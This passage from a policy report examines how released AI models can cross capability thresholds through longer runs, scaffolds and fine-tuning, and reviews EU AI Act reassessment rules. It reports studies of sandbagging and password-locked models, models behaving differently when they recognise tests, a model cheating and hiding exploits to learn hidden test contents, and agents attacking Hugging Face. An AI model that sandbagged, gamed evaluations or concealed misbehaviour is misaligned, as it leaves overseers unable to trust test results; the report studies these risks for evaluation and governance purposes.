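The gains in the top two rows varied widely from model to model. Software gains were small partly because testers already use big budgets there. In medicine, by contrast, every model had levelled off within the usual small budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when the model can tell whether it has succeeded. A model can see whether a program runs or crashes, but a wrong answer to a medical question goes uncorrected until a patient or doctor acts on it.

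Longer runs seem more likely to carry a model over a threshold for hacking than over one for biology. A model that is hacking gets constant feedback from the system it is attacking, and all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on a set of 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A model that advises a novice on laboratory work gets no such feedback unless the novice reports back. Wallace and colleagues found that letting gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and take the most common answer did not raise its scores. A model with web access and a patient user might still gain from longer runs.

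Real attackers also face limits that the tests leave out. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, for instance when searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would be hard to hide.

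Ord explored what longer runs mean for thresholds based on training compute. He drew on earlier studies in which ten times as much inference compute often helped about as much as 3 to 10 times as much training compute, and proposed a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs roughly like a model trained with 2.8 orders of magnitude more compute, or about 10^27 FLOP. The model in the earlier example, a factor of 4 below its threshold, would need runs about 7 times as long. At the ends of Ord's range, the runs would need to be 4 or 16 times as long. Longer runs would not trigger a notice to a regulator, because they involve no further training.

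Ord himself is cautious about the formula. Models often reach a plateau beyond which more compute doesn't help, and he doubted that a model of GPT-4's level could use 100,000 times its normal compute. However, researchers have kept raising the amount of compute that models can use before they plateau. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on FrontierMath, the oldest models in their study levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving.

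Ord also thought that expensive runs would make open-weight models less dangerous, because each user would have to pay for computing that the developer used to pay for in training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that longer runs narrow the gap between open and closed models, so a malicious user may prefer an open model, whose safeguards can be bypassed without trickery. Which is right depends on how much compute an attack needs. Ord's argument works for someone who wants to run a model at the scale of a commercial service, but at AISI's figure of $10 a run, the cost does not protect a company from a single attacker.

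Ord considered counting inference toward the compute threshold but saw a serious difficulty, because the threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. He suggested lowering the threshold for models trained to benefit from long runs, though this would make the line less clear. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that rules on training compute need companion rules for inference.

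### Has a released model crossed a named threshold this way?

The gains from further training, fine-tuning, scaffolds and longer runs are well established, but none of these studies documents a model that crossed a named threshold through any of them after its developer had found it below that threshold.

A few cases come close to a released model being pushed over a threshold. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to try to push it over "High", but the attempt failed. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint clearly outperformed the earlier one, but AISI did not compare either with a company's threshold, and success on an undefended network would not show that a model had crossed a threshold like OpenAI's "Critical", which requires success against hardened systems. OpenAI found that Astra was "Critical" with the right tools and access, but it made that finding before release. In July 2025, OpenAI treated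 ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use other tools, as "High" in biology, three months after releasing o3, which it had placed below that level. OpenAI assessed ChatGPT agent as a new product, so this was an ordinary determination at release. If OpenAI had given o3 the same abilities in a series of small updates, the crossing would have been easier to miss.

Few cases of a released model crossing a threshold would be recorded even if they were common. Developers increasingly apply the stricter safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and later gains in that model's capability would not count as a new crossing. For other models, someone would have to retest the old model with current methods and compare the result with the threshold. Companies have more reason to spend that effort on their next model, unless the law or their own policy requires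 them to retest old ones.

AISI has come closest to testing whether longer runs push released models over a threshold. It ran ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on the same hacking tasks with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, and published how their success rates rose. It did not compare those rates with the levels at which the developers had judged the models safe to release. A developer could make that comparison for its own models fairly cheaply. At AISI's average cost, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model.

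## Why do assessments miss abilities that a model already has?

A released model can score higher on a retest because someone has since found a way to get more out of it. It can also score higher with no change to the model, because the first test was too weak. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as exhibiting an ability if it does well on the prompts that testers use, and as possessing the ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. Assessments miss abilities that a model possesses but does not exhibit. Asking a model to translate French like a professional is a reasonable prompt, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not, because the prompt then supplies the ability.

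Scaffolds and longer runs need a slightly different rule. The assessment missed an ability if a competent team could have got the higher score on the day of the test, with the tools and money then available. If the score depended on something invented later, the model gained the ability after the test. Better testing reduces misses, but developers can only allow for later gains with a safety margin or find them by testing again.

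### Ordinary reasons for a low score

Rewording a prompt can be enough to change a model's score. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a study in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Many thresholds concern help for novices, so a tester may pose as a novice and could then get weaker answers than an attacker who claimed to be a chemist.

A refusal can lower a model's score without showing that the model lacks the ability being tested. Suppose a model answers 48 of 100 questions correctly, gets 32 wrong and refuses 20. It scores 48% if the refusals count as wrong, 60% if testers drop them and 68% if they count as correct, which is how OpenAI scored Astra's refusals on a biology test. If the developer had chosen 65% as the sign of a possible crossing, only the last and most cautious method would flag the model. None of these scores shows how the model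 would have answered the 20 questions, so it is better to test a version that does not refuse. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to give their evaluation teams access to such a version where appropriate. Samwald and colleagues also ask for enough staff and engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that artificially lower the results.

Bugs are common enough to affect the schedule. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing. METR first tries the model on a small separate set of tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

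Testers can also miss an ability by making too few attempts. If a model completes an attack 5% of the time, five attempts have only a 23% chance of producing at least one success, and it takes 59 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. METR runs each task six times. A model that fails all six could still have a success rate of up to 39%, at the 95% confidence level. This has little effect on METR's overall estimate, which averages over many tasks, but it matters a great deal when a threshold depends on whether a model can carry out a particular attack.

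Near the limit of its ability, a model normally succeeds on some attempts at a task and fails on others. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. A developer can allow for this by counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' reported methods with the EU Code, includes results scored this way over five attempts. This scoring suits an attacker who can fail repeatedly with little consequence, but it overstates the danger when one failure would expose the attacker.

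### Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

A model may also perform below its ability because of its training or instructions. Researchers call strategic underperformance "sandbagging". Greenblatt and colleagues worry that a capable model with unintended goals might behave safely only while someone is testing it, and that a developer might hide a model's abilities from auditors, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

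Natural cases of missed ability are hard to study because researchers rarely know what the true score should have been. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid abilities in models deliberately, training each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Most of the strong models had 7 billion parameters, and for most tasks the weak model had about 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password on programming, mathematics, finding errors in code, and multiple-choice questions.

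Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Examples from one subject usually unlocked the others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. Training on a subject that had never been locked helped much less.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their real ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens what Anthropic could conclude from low scores in its 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which tried to bring out weapons-related and hacking abilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

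The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where people can recognise a good answer but can't write one. In one method, the model attempted 640 problems, and they trained it on 64 of the best attempts, repeating the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the model's ability in programming and in finding errors. It worked less well in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a model so bad at the subject that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

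Testers assessing a threshold may lack good examples, since nobody can demonstrate an attack that no human has thought of. In hacking, they can at least check whether an attempt succeeded, so reinforcement learning may still work. For a novel biological threat, they would have neither demonstrations nor a quick, safe check, so hidden ability would be hardest to recover there.

The experiment probably makes recovery look easier than it would be in a real case. A password is a simple switch, and the researchers had trained the models to be good at the hidden task. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards. The researchers did not study models that developers had deliberately made resistant to fine-tuning.

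*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) recovers hidden abilities by editing a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights. On multiple-choice questions, the edits recovered as much hidden ability as fine-tuning did in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They also recovered hidden programming ability in three models specialised in code. These results contradict an earlier benchmark, *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025). According to the newer paper, that benchmark found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities but steering a model's activations could not.

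*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares a model, with its weights unchanged, when it answers honestly and when it sandbags. Attention heads, the components that determine which earlier parts of a text influence the next word, worked together differently in the two conditions. When the researchers switched off the heads whose connections had changed the most, the model regained much of its suppressed performance and largely kept its honest performance. Keeping the honest performance suggests that the intervention removed the suppression rather than simply disturbing the model.

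These methods require access to a model's internals, which an outside tester who can only send requests does not have. Under the Code, signatories are to give evaluation teams access to activations where appropriate. Even with access, a tester who raises a real model's score from 40 to 55 cannot tell whether 55 is the limit. The researchers, by contrast, knew the true score because they had hidden the ability themselves. Signs of sandbagging also may not carry over from one case to another. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, the signal worked across different sets of questions but not across different ways of hiding the ability.

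### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test can score too high or too low. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that recognises a benchmark and finds its answer key, so its score reflects the ability being tested plus its skill at web research and at exploiting the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that tests of behaviour can also err in either direction, which is one reason AISI's results on Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks are hard to interpret.

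Models often mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test, as Astra did in Apollo's tests, but such a remark does not show that recognizing the test changed the result. OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether it does. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, a model behaved covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated. In that experiment, recognizing the test made the model look safer than it was.

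This evidence concerns how a model behaves, whereas most thresholds concern what it can do. The experiment did not show that a model would deliberately fail a hacking test it recognised. Testers could use the same method to check for this, by running a capability test with and without the model's reasoning about evaluation and comparing the scores. The method works only while such reasoning is visible. AISI found that Astra could do much harder mathematics than its predecessor without writing down any reasoning, which suggests that testers should not rely on this visibility for long.

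METR drew some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour, which included cheating and concealment, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers could not check for this in a traditional evaluation before deployment, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

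### When the tasks are too easy

A test can also miss an ability because none of its tasks are hard enough to reveal it. METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results, which requires tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

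METR does not give precise estimates above 16 hours, but The Decoder reports that METR thought its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. A saturated test can therefore still show whether a model has crossed some thresholds. A result of "at least 16 hours" would be enough to conclude that a model had crossed an 8-hour threshold, but not to determine whether it had crossed a 60-hour one.

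Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's results even less conclusive. With a hypothetical threshold of 60 hours, METR's three estimates support every possible answer:

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% range | Against a 60-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Undecided |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range | Above |

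Discarding the attempts produced such a wide range because it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Which method makes sense depends on the threshold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. This is some evidence of hacking skill, though it shows little about whether the model could have done the assigned work. A developer assessing a hacking threshold should therefore not treat such runs simply as failures.

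When a test fails in this way, a developer can fall back on other test scores and the long-term trend, as METR did when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That is reasonable for a model that appears to be well below a threshold, but it would be much weaker evidence for a model close to one, because a particular model can jump ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did in hacking.

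Longer tasks would fix the test itself. METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites reporting that Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grew about 3.5-fold between May, when METR announced the 16-hour limit, and the November update. Test designers would have to lengthen their hardest tasks at the same pace to avoid reaching the limit again, and measuring how long each task takes a person becomes more expensive as tasks get longer.

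METR also added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Poor results on such tasks are better evidence that a model is below a threshold for automating AI research than a saturated programming test is. However, someone else might have elicited better work from the same models.

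Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmarks instead overstate what models can do. He says that models have far shorter horizons in data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI than they do on METR's tasks, because real work is messier. If he is right, thresholds set on benchmark horizons would produce false alarms. His objection is strongest for research, where it is often unclear whether a result is good, and weaker for hacking, where an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked.

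### How hard should testers try?

The EU Code's answer is that testers should try at least as hard as the people they are worried about. Samwald and colleagues call for state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both the risk of bringing out too little and the risk of the model deceiving its testers. They suggest adjusting inference compute, scaffolds and tools, and using fine-tuning and better prompts. At a minimum, signatories must match two things:

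- the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario they are assessing;
- the expected context of use, including tools in the products they plan and, unless they can rule out a similar use, tools they know people already use with similar models.

Under the second requirement, a developer cannot ignore a scaffold just because a competitor's customers built it. The requirement does not cover scaffolds that nobody has built yet, so the safety margin has to cover those.

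The first requirement depends heavily on which attacker the developer has in mind. For security against theft, the Code describes one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The Code does not prescribe this group for elicitation, but the description gives an idea of scale. AISI paid an average of $10 for a long hacking run, so a tenth of that budget would buy about 10,000 runs. If a developer worried about such a group but tried each task only six times, it would be testing against a much weaker attacker.

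*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that developers are often opaque about how they assess models. It recommends that they specify which threat actor each evaluation is meant to represent, so that outsiders can examine the assumptions and compare systems. A finding that a model is below the threshold means something different for a novice with a chat window than for a funded team that can fine-tune the model.

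Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats the automation of AI research differently from misuse. Assessments of misuse have to be conservative because outsiders may put far more effort into getting dangerous help from a model than the company put into testing it. But the company does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research, so it may use its own progress, alongside tests, as evidence of whether a model is near that threshold.

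### How large should the safety margin be?

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a time horizon of 10 hours and wants to know how low a measured score should trigger its safeguards. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a realistic idea of the measurement error. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so the true value could plausibly be about 2.2 times the estimate. The developer also assumes that users will extend the model's horizon by half after release, a factor of 1.5. The trigger is then

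10 hours ÷ (2.2 × 1.5) ≈ 3 hours.

A model measured at 2 hours 42 minutes would be just below the trigger, so the developer could release it without the extra safeguards. If the developer instead guessed that users would later double the horizon, the trigger would fall to just under 2 hours 20 minutes, and the same model would need the safeguards.

Measurement error can matter just as much. The top of the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate. With an error that large and later gains of 1.5 times, the trigger would be about 1 hour 13 minutes, and the developer would put safeguards on many models that were far below 10 hours. A developer that wants fewer false alarms can justify a smaller margin by using a more precise test. Multiplying the two factors is cautious because it assumes both that the test underestimated the model and that the model later improved.

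Some evidence can help in choosing the size of the first factor. METR (2026) reports that its errors have historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction, and larger for models that begin to saturate its tasks. Those figures do not include elicitation failures that affect every run in the same way. Such failures can be large. In AISI's hacking tests, bigger token budgets let the best models complete tasks about seven times as long. A tester could remove most of that sevenfold gap by paying for longer runs instead of adding it to the margin.

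The evidence does not transfer well between fields. When METR applied its method to tasks that require a model to see and use a computer screen, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on its usual software tasks. In biology the difficulty is more basic. A developer can say a score of 70 on written questions is ten points below its chosen limit of 80, but nobody knows how much real help those ten points represent for a novice. A developer can give a precautionary rating without estimating that, as OpenAI did for Astra in biology.

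Google DeepMind leaves a margin by setting "alert thresholds" below its main capability thresholds. They are meant to flag that a model may reach a main threshold before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the main one and draws up a response plan, which usually includes stronger security or safeguards on use. The company calls the gap between the two thresholds a safety buffer, and may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress is too fast for it. Its account of this process gives no figure for the buffer. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a buffer meant to last six months between assessments would have to allow for roughly a threefold increase.

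The company can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the main threshold and that the risks are acceptable. This is sensible when the original alert was too cautious, but it gives a company that wants to release a model some room to dismiss the warning. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes other parts of the framework's latest version but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind says it will involve outside experts "as needed" when a model reaches an alert threshold, so the company decides when to involve them.

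## Who must reassess a model after release, and what triggers it?

A safety margin covers only the later improvement that the developer expected. If a model improves more than that, someone has to notice, test it again and decide what to do. EU rules require the original developer to keep assessing its model throughout its lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model takes on its own duties only if it uses a very large amount of compute.

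### The developer's own updates

The European Commission treats a provider's further work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider must continue assessing risk after release. The Commission suggests combining ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

If GPT-6.1 Astra came from more reinforcement learning on Astra's base model, the Commission would treat the two as versions of one model. OpenAI would probably not have had to notify the Commission again, but it would have had to assess the new version before offering it.

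The same reading can also delay a developer's duties. Models already on the market when the duties began have extra time to comply, and the Commission applies that extra time throughout their lifecycle. If the guidelines are read literally, a company could release a model in June 2025, improve it greatly with further training in 2026, and still have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines don't limit how much a provider can improve an old model and still keep the later deadline.

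It is also unclear whether training after release counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Recital 111 of the Act counts compute for activities that enhance the model "prior to deployment", including fine-tuning. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning compute likely counts. But a developer that released a model at 9×10^24 FLOP and then added 2×10^24 of reinforcement learning could argue that only the compute used before release counts. The Commission's broad view of the lifecycle suggests that the later training counts too, since otherwise a developer could stay below the threshold by releasing early and finishing the training afterwards.

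### What obliges a developer to look again

For companies that have signed the Code of Practice, the continuing duty has specific triggers. Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the model's risks. Samwald and colleagues give these examples:

- The model's abilities, its tendencies or the resources available to it have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute.
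- People use the model in materially different ways or build it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- One of the conditions that the company listed in its report as invalidating its reasoning has come about.
- New evidence, such as a much better evaluation method, suggests that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

Some of these triggers can apply even when the model has not changed. If a company had tested a model's hacking skills only in short runs, AISI's results with larger token budgets would be a reason to test it again. An incident at another company can also count, because the Code's definition of a similar model can include other companies' models. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a rival with a comparable model would have had reason to check whether its assessment still held.

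Small improvements also add up. Suppose a company has a threshold of 60 on a hacking test and a safety margin of eight points, and its report justified release on a score of 48. One update raises the score to 50 and the next to 53. Each increase looks small, but the second takes the model past 52, the highest score that keeps the margin. The company has to check the model against the justification in its report, so comparing the second update only with the first is not enough.

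The deadline depends on whether the company caused the change. If it deliberately changes the model, it must finish a new full risk assessment and update the report before offering the changed version. For other triggers, such as an incident or a scaffold that a customer invents, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for reassessment. The Code does not specify a number of days. After approving the updated report, the company normally has five business days to give it to the AI Office.

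The rule for deliberate changes would have suited a case like Mythos Preview, whose newer checkpoint did clearly better than the earlier one in AISI's simulated attacks. A signatory making such a change to a model on the EU market would have had to complete a full assessment first, if it accepted that the change was material. The company makes that judgement itself, and if it decides that a change is immaterial, it does not have to send an update.

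For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. On that schedule, a report on Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, would be due by early March 2027. The company can skip the report in three cases:

- The model's abilities, tendencies and available resources have not changed since the last report.
- The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
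- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk that the company has identified.

A company can check its own records to see whether it has retrained a model or given it new tools. To find out whether customers can now get more from the same model, it has to run a test that it might not otherwise run. Skipping a report because a new release is coming is also risky, because plans change. If a company skipped its September report because it expected to launch a better model in October, and then shelved the launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, it would have to send the report after all.

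Companies that have not signed the Code must show by other means that they comply. The Commission warns that it may send them more requests for information, because it will know less about their methods and will need details of changes they make to their models.

### Monitoring after release

A developer can learn about customers' scaffolds and new uses only by looking for them. The Code requires signatories to monitor a model from its release until they retire it from the market. Samwald and colleagues suggest collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, supporting public leaderboards, and searching software repositories, known malware and online forums. A developer searching repositories might find a scaffold that makes the model much better at hacking, and could then use that scaffold in its own tests.

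A developer that hosts its model can also use privacy-preserving methods to analyse customers' questions and the model's answers, and it can read reasoning that it hides from customers. A developer that has published the weights cannot do this for copies running on other people's machines and has to rely on public evidence, so monitoring is weakest for the models that outsiders can modify most freely.

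Outside evaluators can find things the developer has missed, and the Code protects them. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules. Its disclosure policy normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A signatory also may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission, so the tests remain useful for later versions.

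A signatory must report a serious incident within a fixed time, counted from the day it learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack, so the five-day limit would have expired on 25 July. The dispute over internal use includes whether the duty covered an attack during testing.

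The AI Office has also opened its own channels, which according to Mätzler include a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for companies that build products on others' models to report to it. These companies may be among the first to notice that a model can do something its developer did not report.

### The exemption for similar models

Fully assessing a model that differs little from one already assessed would waste testers' time. The Code therefore lets a signatory compare a model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published, or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report sent to the AI Office. There must also be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

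A company needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which the Code assumes it has for its own models. For another developer's model, it needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights, so a competitor's hosted model will rarely qualify as a reference.

The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, and if it scores no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company must also know of no difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that it could expect to materially increase the risk. The company may disregard minor gains in ability that add no material risk.

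If the model qualifies, the company does not have to use independent evaluators before release, give them access afterwards, or publish a summary of its Model Report.

The exemption could become a loophole if a company compared each version only with the last and found every change negligible. The wording seems to prevent this, because a reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a version that used the exemption has skipped part of it. But lightweight benchmarks could still miss a difference between two models, which might score the same in short runs and differ greatly at 50 million tokens. Samwald and colleagues ask for a safety margin wide enough to cover such uncertainty.

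If a reference model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, a company that relied on it has six months to find another reference or do the assessment work it skipped. The company's own model can apparently stay on sale in the meantime, unless the new evidence also undermines the case for that model's safety. Six months is a long time if the danger was revealed by a new way of eliciting abilities that works on both models.

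### When someone else modifies the model

The AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider, so the Commission proposed a test in its guidelines. Under this test, the company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

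If the original model was trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, the threshold for a modification is 10^25 FLOP. A fine-tune that uses 10^22 FLOP, about 0.03% of the original compute, is a thousand times below that threshold. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, the compute above which the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose.

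| Original model | Original training compute | Line for the modifier | How a fine-tune of 10^22 FLOP compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model | 3×10^25, known | 10^25 | 1,000 times too small |
| Systemic-risk model | Unknown | 3.3×10^24 | About 330 times too small |
| Other general-purpose model | 9×10^24, known | 3×10^24 | 300 times too small |
| Other general-purpose model | Unknown | 3.3×10^22 | About 3 times too small |

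A company that modifies the 9×10^24 model can therefore face a threshold 90 times lower only because the original developer has kept its compute secret. A small business could become a provider by making a modification that would have no legal consequences if the developer had published that figure.

When a modification to a systemic-risk model crosses the line, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risk. For other models, the modifier's duties are mostly limited to documenting the modification and the data used for it.

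It can be unclear who has modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the customer chooses the data but the developer usually keeps the weights, and the Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who the modifier is. If the developer counts as the modifier, the change is part of its own model's lifecycle, and the developer's duty to assess covers the change however little compute it used. If the customer downloads the weights and does the same fine-tuning itself, the one-third rule applies, and the customer will almost certainly fall below the rule's compute threshold.

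### Why a third?

The Commission explains that it chose a relative compute threshold because training compute rises with the number of parameters. Training on a given amount of text takes ten times as much compute on a model with ten times as many parameters, so a fixed threshold would catch that modification on large models and miss it on small ones. With a relative threshold, the number of parameters cancels out, and a modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, that means more than about 5.7 trillion.

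This is a good reason to use a fraction, but it does not explain why the fraction should be a third. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. Even if that is right, smaller modifications may too. The fine-tuning behind the large gains that Davidson and colleagues reported typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet its criterion today and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

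The word "indicative" leaves some room for exceptions. A fine-tune of 10^22 FLOP that made a model far better at designing pathogens would meet the Commission's underlying test, a significant change in the model's systemic risk. But the guidelines don't specify whether a modifier can become a provider on that basis alone. On the separate question of whether a model is general-purpose, they explicitly allow exceptions above and below the compute threshold.

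The Commission also assumes that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above the line will change systemic risk. This implies that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications and account for them in its own assessment. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They know of no technique for establishing in advance the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that researchers will develop one soon. If they are right, a developer can test examples of hostile fine-tuning before release but cannot promise that its assessment covers every modification below the line.

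The rule also leaves gaps when several companies are involved. Suppose a company downloads the 9×10^24 model and adds 2×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. This brings the total to 1.1×10^25, so the model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. If the original developer had done the training, it would have had to notify the Commission. But the other company used only 22% of the original compute, so it is probably not a provider and has nothing to report. Three companies could also each add 9×10^24 to the 3×10^25 model, one after another. Together they would nearly double its compute, though each would stay below the line of 10^25. The guidelines do not specify whether the Commission would add such modifications together.

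### Judging the change by behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues hold that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They propose two alternative ways to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed.

The direct way is to test both models extensively. Testers can compare the models' capability profiles (their scores across a range of abilities) or their answers to individual questions. If a fine-tuned model's average score is still 70 but its biology score has risen from 40 to 65, a capability profile would show the change. Comparing individual answers can reveal more, since two models can get the same number of questions right without getting the same ones right.

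The indirect way is to predict the change in behaviour from facts about the modification, such as the fine-tuning method, the compute and the amount of data. This is faster and cheaper. The one-third rule is a simple version of it, but Pacchiardi and colleagues want empirical studies of how well such measures predict actual changes. They do not propose a threshold for either approach, because they regard setting one as a legal and policy question.

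A behavioural rule would fix the main weakness of the one-third rule by catching small fine-tunes that add a dangerous ability. It would take more work to apply, since even someone who fine-tunes a model for customer service would have to test it for changes. If the duty to reassess depended on a bad test result, modifiers would also have a reason to test less rigorously. Limiting the tests to a few dangerous fields would reduce the work. Determined attackers would ignore the rule, so its main benefit would be to catch companies that had made a model more dangerous without meaning to.

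Neither approach, as described, deals well with scaffolds. Building a scaffold uses no training compute, so it never counts towards the one-third line, and Pacchiardi and colleagues leave open how far a framework should consider other parts of a system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes a similar loophole in the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. A company could steer a model with learned prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same.

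Someone who adds tools to a model may still have duties as the provider of an AI system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the law leaves unclear where such a system's boundaries lie and who has the provider's duties when it combines several components. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, notes that a system can move into a stricter legal category when someone repurposes it for a high-risk area. But a better hacking scaffold does not by itself put a system in such a category. The model's original developer is mainly responsible for noticing such a scaffold, through monitoring.

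*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses ways to give original developers more responsibility for what others do with their models. A regulator could require them to block fine-tuning above a set amount of compute, refuse access to customers who have broken the rules before, or revoke access, though these limits work only if the developer still controls the model. It could also make them state at what point a modification is likely to exceed their safety buffer, so that customers know when to ask for a new assessment. Pacchiardi and colleagues' doubts suggest that any such figure would be a guess.

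### What a late determination can still achieve

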